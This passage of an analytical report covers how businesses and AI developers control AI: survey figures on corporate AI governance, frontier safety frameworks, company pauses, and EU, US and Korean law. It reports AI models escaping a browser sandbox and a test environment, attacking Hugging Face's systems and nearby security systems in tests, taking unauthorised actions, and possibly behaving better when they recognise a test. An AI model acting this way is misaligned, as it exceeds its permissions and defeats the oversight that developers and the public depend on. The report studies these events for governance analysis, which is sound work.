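Government surveys include small organisations, which make up the overwhelming majority of businesses but are mostly left out of commercial surveys. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025 technical report* explains that other business surveys often focus on larger organisations with specialist staff, include only a small number of UK respondents in a multi-country sample, or recruit only online.

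The following year's edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered a representative sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

The 24% is a share of businesses that were either using AI or considering it, and those only considering it have little to control yet. This combined group made up 31% of all businesses, and businesses that had already adopted AI made up 21%. Even if every business with security practices had adopted AI, the share among adopters would be only about 35%. "Practices or processes" can also mean anything from a page of advice to a monitored gateway.

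The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those using AI, 17% had no AI policy. Among large businesses (at least 250 employees), 56% had a formal written AI policy. Only 5% of businesses using AI reported tools that made decisions without human involvement.

That 5% is far below the majorities in the Vanson Bourne survey, but the two surveys had very different respondents. Most UK businesses are very small, and a sole trader who uses ChatGPT to draft letters has no automated decisions to report. The questions also differed. An agent can work without routine review and still leave the decisions to a person.

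Official surveys give different figures for how many businesses use AI. Research for the UK government by Technopolis Group and IFF Research, covering 3,500 businesses in early 2025, found that 16% did. The cyber security survey found 21% later that year. The data survey found that 41% of businesses handling digital data used AI, or about 35% of all businesses. Part of the difference may be growth in AI use, but the data survey also explicitly counted free tools and any kind of use. The percentage of "AI users" with a control therefore depends on who is counted as a user.

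### How far the surveys can be trusted

#### What respondents know

Every survey figure so far depends on the respondent knowing the answer. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to choose suitable controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly. Among chief risk officers, the figure was 11%. An executive who can't identify the right control may also not know whether the company has it.

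In the UK cyber security survey, 18% of businesses didn't know whether they held any of three common security certifications, even though the researchers had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. The figures also fell as the evidence got stricter. While 24% of businesses reported having all five types of basic control in the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, 5% reported adhering to the scheme, and 2% to the version that includes an outside technical assessment. This drop doesn't prove that the other businesses misreported their controls, because many may have had working controls and seen no need for a certificate.

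An organisation's confidence in its controls is a poor substitute for testing them. *The State of AI 2026*, by AvePoint, which sells data governance software, found that more than four in five organisations were confident they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet between 62% and 72% of the confident organisations reported AI-related incidents of unauthorised access. Some may have become confident after fixing the weakness, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases.

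#### Who gets asked

Estimates of how many organisations have an AI policy range from about a third to nearly all. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper that put the share at 36.2%. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* gives 43%, from a survey of just over 200 professionals. Stacker's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports 91%, and EY's September survey found 98%.

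These results may all be roughly right for the people surveyed. A public company worth more than $1 billion has lawyers, auditors and a board that expects written policies, so it is believable that nearly all such companies have one. Applying the 98% to businesses in general would be a mistake.

The 79% in Stacker's headline is the share of executives who believed employees worked around the rules, not the share of employees who did so. An executive might have had only three people in mind in a company of thousands.

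#### What counts as a problem

Broad definitions produce some of the most alarming numbers. EY's *拥有互联AI智能体控制机制的组织更有可能报告更大的成本节约*, the Chinese version of its December press release, says 99% of organisations reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair. That could include a deleted database, but also an employee correcting a badly worded email before it went out. Because the figure covers almost every organisation, it can't be used to tell careful companies from reckless ones.

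EY also reported a 99% figure in 2025, for the share of companies with financial losses from "AI-related risks". According to GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*, the most common causes included breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, which have little to do with an agent exceeding its permissions.

Estimates of "AI breaches" are no clearer. In a March poll by EY (2026), 45% of technology executives reported a "confirmed or suspected" leak of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools. The poll doesn't show how many of these leaks were confirmed. A company with good monitoring may also report more leaks than one that doesn't check for them.

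#### Who publishes the figures

Several of the lowest figures for working controls come from companies that sell controls or advice. The security company Netskope, which sells software that enforces rules as employees use AI, publishes Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026). Dataconomy describes a survey of 235 security chiefs co-produced by Saviynt, which sells identity software. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* covers a widely repeated result from the consultancy Deloitte, and Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* covers one from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Accounting Today reports a figure from AuditBoard, which sells software for audit and risk teams.

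| Wording of the result | Share of organisations | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% | EconoTimes, on EY |
| Advanced maturity with real-time policy enforcement | 7% | Cybersecurity Insiders |
| Effective governance of AI access to core business systems | 16% | Dataconomy, on Saviynt |
| A tested response plan for AI failures | about 20% | Insurance Business, on Grant Thornton |
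| Mature governance for agents | 21% | GRC Report, on Deloitte |
| AI security enforced at the point of action | 23% | Cybersecurity Insiders |
| Security practices for AI, among users and likely users | 24% | DSIT and the Home Office |
| A fully implemented AI governance programme | 25% | Accounting Today, on AuditBoard |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, even though they look consistent. A company could have a full governance programme without enforcing any rules in software, and "mature" and "effective" are the respondents' own judgements. Netskope's report gives both 7% and 23% for what sounds like the same thing, so wording alone can triple the figure. The official 24% is useful mainly because it is also low and the government has no product to sell.

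Some results seem to contradict each other because the surveys used different wording. In EY's September survey, 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents, while 92% in Saviynt's lacked full visibility into their "AI identities". An organisation that can detect most but not all unauthorised agents could be in the 92% without being in the 26%. Grant Thornton found that 95% of organisations don't allow agents to make fully autonomous high-stakes decisions without human review. EY's 41% covers "material" decisions, which may not be high-stakes and may still be reviewed by a person.

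PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI, almost none can control it, report finds* says that 85% of organisations can't verify that they apply their AI controls consistently. The 85% seems to be a sum of several answers, including the 15% with no formal governance and the 30% where business units make their own arrangements. That makes it partly the report's interpretation, because a business unit with its own arrangements might check them well.

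Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because the same people answered both questions. EisnerAmper found that 36.2% of organisations had an AI policy and 22% monitored AI use. In Grant Thornton's survey, nearly three in four were piloting or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for it. In Netskope's report, 73% had deployed AI tools and 7% enforced policy in real time. In all three, policies or deployments were more common than monitoring, testing or enforcement, but the results don't show how large the gap is for businesses in general.

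### Why controls lag behind

Speed is the cause with the strongest evidence. In EY's September survey, 47% of respondents acknowledged that their company had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster, a figure also reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). In EY's March poll of 500 technology leaders at US organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive checks before launch, according to State of AI. These answers are somewhat credible because they don't make the respondents look good.

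Leaders give a different impression when asked about their priorities. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% named strong governance and access controls among their highest priorities, and only 26% named deploying AI as fast as possible. But a manager may sincerely value governance in general and still skip a review to meet a launch deadline.

Teams are more tempted to skip reviews when they are slow. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report for which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, which AWS describes as "pushing it underground". EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that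 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. That figure alone doesn't show that the reviews work badly, because a review that finds problems will probably delay some projects.

Unapproved tools partly result from these delays, but they also make controls harder to introduce, because a company can't place an enforcement point in front of a tool it doesn't know about. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of respondents reported such tools. In EY's March poll, 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne they had uploaded company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the risk, and thought blocking access didn't work. Banning a tool without providing a useful approved alternative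 may just move the data somewhere the company can't monitor.

Unclear ownership probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. PPC Land reports that 29% of organisations have no single person accountable for AI risk, and 37% of respondents to the Vanson Bourne survey said AI had caused confusion about who owns a decision. Without an owner, nobody has the job of replacing a shared password or checking the stop button. But naming an owner isn't enough if that person lacks the knowledge, as the 11% figure for chief risk officers suggests.

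Cost is harder to assess because few of the surveys measured it directly. The UK cyber security survey found that 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for responding to security incidents, compared with 21% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. A plan takes staff time at a company of any size, so cost is a plausible reason for the difference, although small businesses also have fewer systems to protect. Cost seems to be less of an obstacle to controls at large companies. In the Vanson Bourne survey, security, privacy and governance were the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%.

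For large companies, the delay seems to come more from deadlines and slow reviews than from a lack of money. The Brazilian bank Bradesco tries to reduce it by sorting projects by risk before they start. According to Markovic, its staff answer questions such as whether a project uses personal data, runs live, or requires a person to stay involved. The answers determine the project's risk and the controls it needs. A low-risk trial can then avoid a review designed for a payments system, which gives its team less reason to hide it. The method depends on honest answers, however, and a team in a hurry has an incentive to describe its project as low-risk.

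## Company commitments and legal duties

AI developers write most of their own safety rules and can set them aside, just as some companies skip their own governance reviews to meet a deadline. Whether a developer follows its rules depends largely on who can find out about a breach and what those people can do about it.

It also depends on what the rule requires. Some rules require only a document, such as a published safety plan. Others require a procedure, such as a review before each release, or a working control, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.

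### What can hold a company to its word

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its filters pass a test. The filters fail two days before the scheduled launch.

| Source of pressure | Who can act | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, journalists, job applicants | Criticise the company or go elsewhere | They may never learn about the failed test |
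| Internal authority | Safety officer, chief executive, board | Refuse to approve the launch | They all have an interest in the company's success |
| Contract | A customer whose contract contains the promise | End the contract or sue | It covers only what the two sides agreed |
| Regulator | A public authority | Demand records, fine the company, sometimes order changes | It needs a law that gives it these powers |
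| Courts | Anyone with a legal claim | Award damages or order the company to stop | Cases are slow, and the evidence is inside the company |

Only people inside the company are likely to know about the failed test before Thursday. Outsiders mostly influence the company by making it expect trouble later.

Reputation matters to companies partly because it affects hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had led them to choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits did so, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers, but recruits can only exert this pressure over practices they know about.

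### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, and its case shows how the process works:

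1. The framework defines the threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal.
2. OpenAI tested Astra. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it.
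3. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements.
4. Experts had Astra attack a hardened browser. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.
5. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation and concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

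Acting at step 3 was sensible, because waiting for proof would have meant developing a Critical model under weaker security. But the last step depends on judgement, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and whether they do can't be decided by a number. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account checks had to catch the remaining 8.5%.

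OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a launch is safe enough. That person is also responsible for the company's revenue. A committee of the board oversees the process.

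The advice also depends on how the company organises its experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it. According to both accounts, subjects such as biology and cybersecurity have separate leaders, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Specialists may judge their own subject better this way, but a risk that falls between two subjects could get less attention.

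#### When progress doubles

Some thresholds are harder to measure than the ability to break into a browser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, includes one for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

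"Double" has a particular meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing and their methods become three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective computing

Doubling the rate of progress fits two normal years into one. The two years' gains multiply, so the answer is 81 rather than 18. Anthropic still has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI systems doing research, which nobody can observe.

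### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The comparison uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that resists control |
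| What crossing a threshold requires | Planned safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development | A safety case (an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable) before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board | Chief executive or delegate, advised by staff | Internal governance bodies |
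| If rivals are less careful | Makes its strictest standards recommendations to the industry | May adjust its requirements | Makes its security levels recommendations to the industry |

All three demand documents and procedures and lead to some working controls. Anthropic is the most specific about biological weapons, where it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An outsider could test that promise, which would be much harder to do with "safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk".

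None of the three companies needs an outsider's permission to go ahead. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve a risk report when its case for continuing relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. This check is useful because that argument is tempting, but it is internal to the company.

### What the companies strengthened, weakened and removed

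OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for loosening requirements in response to a rival's release, including that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change.

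OpenAI also stopped treating political manipulation as a danger to test for before release, and left it to its terms of service and monitoring after release. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's law and the EU's code of practice, listed harmful manipulation among its risks. The EU code requires developers to consider this risk, so OpenAI seems to have brought manipulation back because of outside rules.

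Anthropic made the largest change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy.

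The argument has some force, but every developer can make it. If each company relaxes its rules because it expects the others to relax theirs, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer to. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising that if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise helps only if Anthropic knows it is ahead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

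In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise it, but holds the company responsible for the impression that it was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi agrees that openly dropping a commitment is better than silently breaking it later, but objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

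The pause commitment was never a strong restraint, because the company could delete it. But it gave staff and journalists a definite standard to cite, and its removal is a loss.

Anthropic strengthened its disclosure at the same time. It now promises a risk report every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. The policy requires outside experts to review a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

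Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but a company can avoid a safeguard by redefining the threshold shortly before a model reaches it, so the published record of changes is worth reading.

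### Whether companies kept their commitments

The broadest study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the commitments they made from 2023. The average score was about half of the available points. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft. As with the AI Agent Index, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a missing control.

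Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety document only weeks after people could use it. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include publishing safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge, which Google denied. The commitments set no deadline for publication, so the dispute could not be settled from their text.

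Specific goals are easier to check. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It reported success on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it had published the test and the deadline in advance, so outsiders at least know what it claims to have achieved.

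### When companies paused their work

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work. OpenAI's pauses followed a security incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Company | What it paused | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
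| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | The need for stronger evidence of safe behaviour | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by its agents | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of its newest frontier model | Filters against misuse not yet good enough | Six weeks, possibly longer |

Reinforcement learning, the training that OpenAI paused, rewards a model for completing tasks, often with tools it could misuse. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its pre-release models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause.

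The pauses are good evidence that safety staff can sometimes win an argument inside these companies, but weaker evidence that the frameworks are binding. The clearest case of a threshold causing a pause is OpenAI's decision on 7 August to stop work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The two-week training pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

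Anthropic's release delay, announced on 30 November, seems to have been voluntary rather than required by the RSP. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also limited employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

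OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to pause training, what counted as a fix and when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The new safeguards may well have justified restarting, but OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree. The public learned of both companies' pauses only after they had begun, so reputation could do little to influence the companies.

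In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. A month later, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training continues. This would apply a procedure earlier in a model's development, which makes sense after an accident that happened before release.

### Rules for training the model

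Safety frameworks direct a company's staff, while a constitution or code of conduct is meant to direct the model. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways, includes a few firm prohibitions, and prioritises not undermining human oversight.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal (2026), reports that the code would require a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

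Microsoft's draft is therefore only a document so far. Anthropic's constitution affects how Claude behaves, much as refusal training does, but it has no enforcement point that could stop a violation. Under the RSP, once AI research is automated, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for training that conflicts with the constitution. This could catch an employee who secretly trained Claude to behave differently.

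### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more working controls than the companies' frameworks do. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit (European Commission, *AI Act*).

If a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants, most duties fall on the company that built it, which the Act calls the provider.

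| Duty | What the provider must do | What the duty demands |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify risks, reduce them and test the system against measures set in advance, throughout its life | A procedure |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | A working control |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | A working control and a procedure |
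| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and protect the system against attacks such as corrupted training data | A working control |

The bank must also assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act can require a stop button and a trained officer, but as the Minab case showed, neither guarantees that the officer will notice a mistake. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

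#### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as loan scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
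| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the same two high-risk dates. Other changes took effect sooner. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that providers had until 2 December 2026 to adopt technical means to mark AI-generated content, three months earlier than lawmakers had planned. Marking is a working control because software has to add a signal that other software can detect. The Omnibus also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, leaving the Commission to add AI requirements under the machinery rules.

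#### For and against the delay

The main argument for delay is that companies didn't know how to comply. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn such words into specific tests. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the first draft to reach formal public consultation, on quality management, did so only that October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives legal uncertainty as the reason for the postponement, which Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

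One argument against the delay is that a loan applicant whom a faulty system rejects in early 2027 will not have the safeguards that the Act's original schedule would have provided. The effects may last much longer than the 16-month delay, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch before December 2027.

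Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postponed these requirements without reducing them. If she is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to when the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will start then whether the standards are finished early or are late again.

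The delay was reasonable for accuracy, because providers need to know which test counts, but it is much harder to justify for logging. Engineers have known for decades how to make software record its actions, and a bank that kept imperfect logs in 2026 could improve them once a standard existed.

#### Powers over general-purpose models

The EU has stronger powers over the models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Duties for these general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not postpone.

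Every provider must write technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties combine documents, procedures and working controls. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice.

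The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other law described here comes as close to making a developer's safeguards enforceable from outside. But the powers are four months old, and their effect will depend on whether the office has enough experts to challenge a developer's own tests.

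Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising many products made by the developer of the underlying model. National authorities still supervise areas such as policing, border control and banking. Where the AI Office is in charge, one regulator can examine both a chatbot and its model, instead of separate authorities each examining only one.

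### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
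- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It mostly requires documents and procedures. It does not specify which filter a developer must use or how well the filter must work. But a developer that promises a working control in its published framework can break the law by failing to provide it.

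A developer can reduce this risk by promising less, or by putting its promises in different documents. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its RSP. OpenAI likewise treats its Preparedness Framework as including practices the law does not require, and published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets the legal requirements. A company that broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy might therefore not violate SB 53, though the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

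Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of the total, and the largest developers earn far more. The law probably influences companies more through publicity and its protection of employees than through fines.

An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the framework did not require those safeguards for that model. The accusation was not enforcement, but the group could make it only because the law had required OpenAI to publish the framework.

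New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it mainly requires documents and procedures, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could develop more expertise than a prosecutor who deals with AI only occasionally.

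### The federal government

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements while trying to limit state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since only Congress or a court can set aside a state law.

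| Date in 2026 | Federal step | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| May | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | A voluntary procedure |
| June | An executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to powerful models | A voluntary procedure |
| August | A framework for government review of frontier models | A voluntary procedure |
| September | The White House accord on "super intelligence" | Voluntary procedures, including audits and board oversight |

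Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier focus on speed. Under the June order, the government could examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). The process for deciding which models qualify is classified.

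The August framework is also hard for outsiders to check. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published it. Smaller developers can't easily prepare for a review whose rules they haven't seen, and journalists can't report when a company breaks them.

Six companies signed the September accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gives a company's board a reason to ask for an audit, but a company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

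The government can act forcefully without a dedicated AI law. In June, its ban on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. That order had an immediate effect, but it targeted one company and followed no published standard. A law with known thresholds would take longer to put in place but would be much easier for companies to plan around and for courts to review.

Congress may now consider a law to regulate AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to make the accord binding, and House Democrats, who won a majority in November, have called AI regulation a top priority. Rep. Lieu's office has drawn attention to a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Amodei wants a law that covers risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development. He favours letting the federal standards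 centre, CAISSI, decide when a developer must pause training. This would take the decision away from the company's chief executive, who keeps it under all of the voluntary frameworks.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to domestic companies and to foreign ones that serve Korean users. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. For "high-impact" uses, such as medical care and loan decisions, companies must have a risk management plan, human oversight, and records of their safety measures. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to incidents.

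The act therefore requires documents, procedures and working controls, including some that Europe has postponed until late 2027. But its fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The maximum fine is less than a large developer would pay to employ one engineer to build the controls. The act's effect will depend more on whether the science ministry uses its powers to investigate companies and order them to fix violations than on the fines.

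## Independent checks and technical proof of compliance

A fine or a public promise has little force if nobody outside the company can tell whether it complies. Verification means giving an outsider good grounds to believe that a control exists and works. The strength of those grounds depends largely on how much access the outsider gets.

Suppose a developer says that a monitor watches all its training runs and pauses any agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

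| Form of check | What the outsider gets access to | What the outsider can learn about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Nothing private | What the developer says it does |
| Certification | Internal policies, a sample of records, interviews | Whether staff follow a procedure for running and reviewing it |
| Testing through the product | An account, or a model shortly before release | Very little, because the monitor works only during training |
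| Inspection of logs and staff | Internal systems and the people who run them | Which escapes it caught, and some of those it missed |
| Proof from hardware | Signed measurements from the machines | Whether the monitor's code was running |

The order is rough, since a certification auditor reads internal records that a tester with an account never sees. Deeper access also doesn't always reveal whether a control works, which is more useful to know. A signed measurement can show almost beyond doubt that the monitor's code was running, but the monitor may still miss most escapes.

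### What certificates establish

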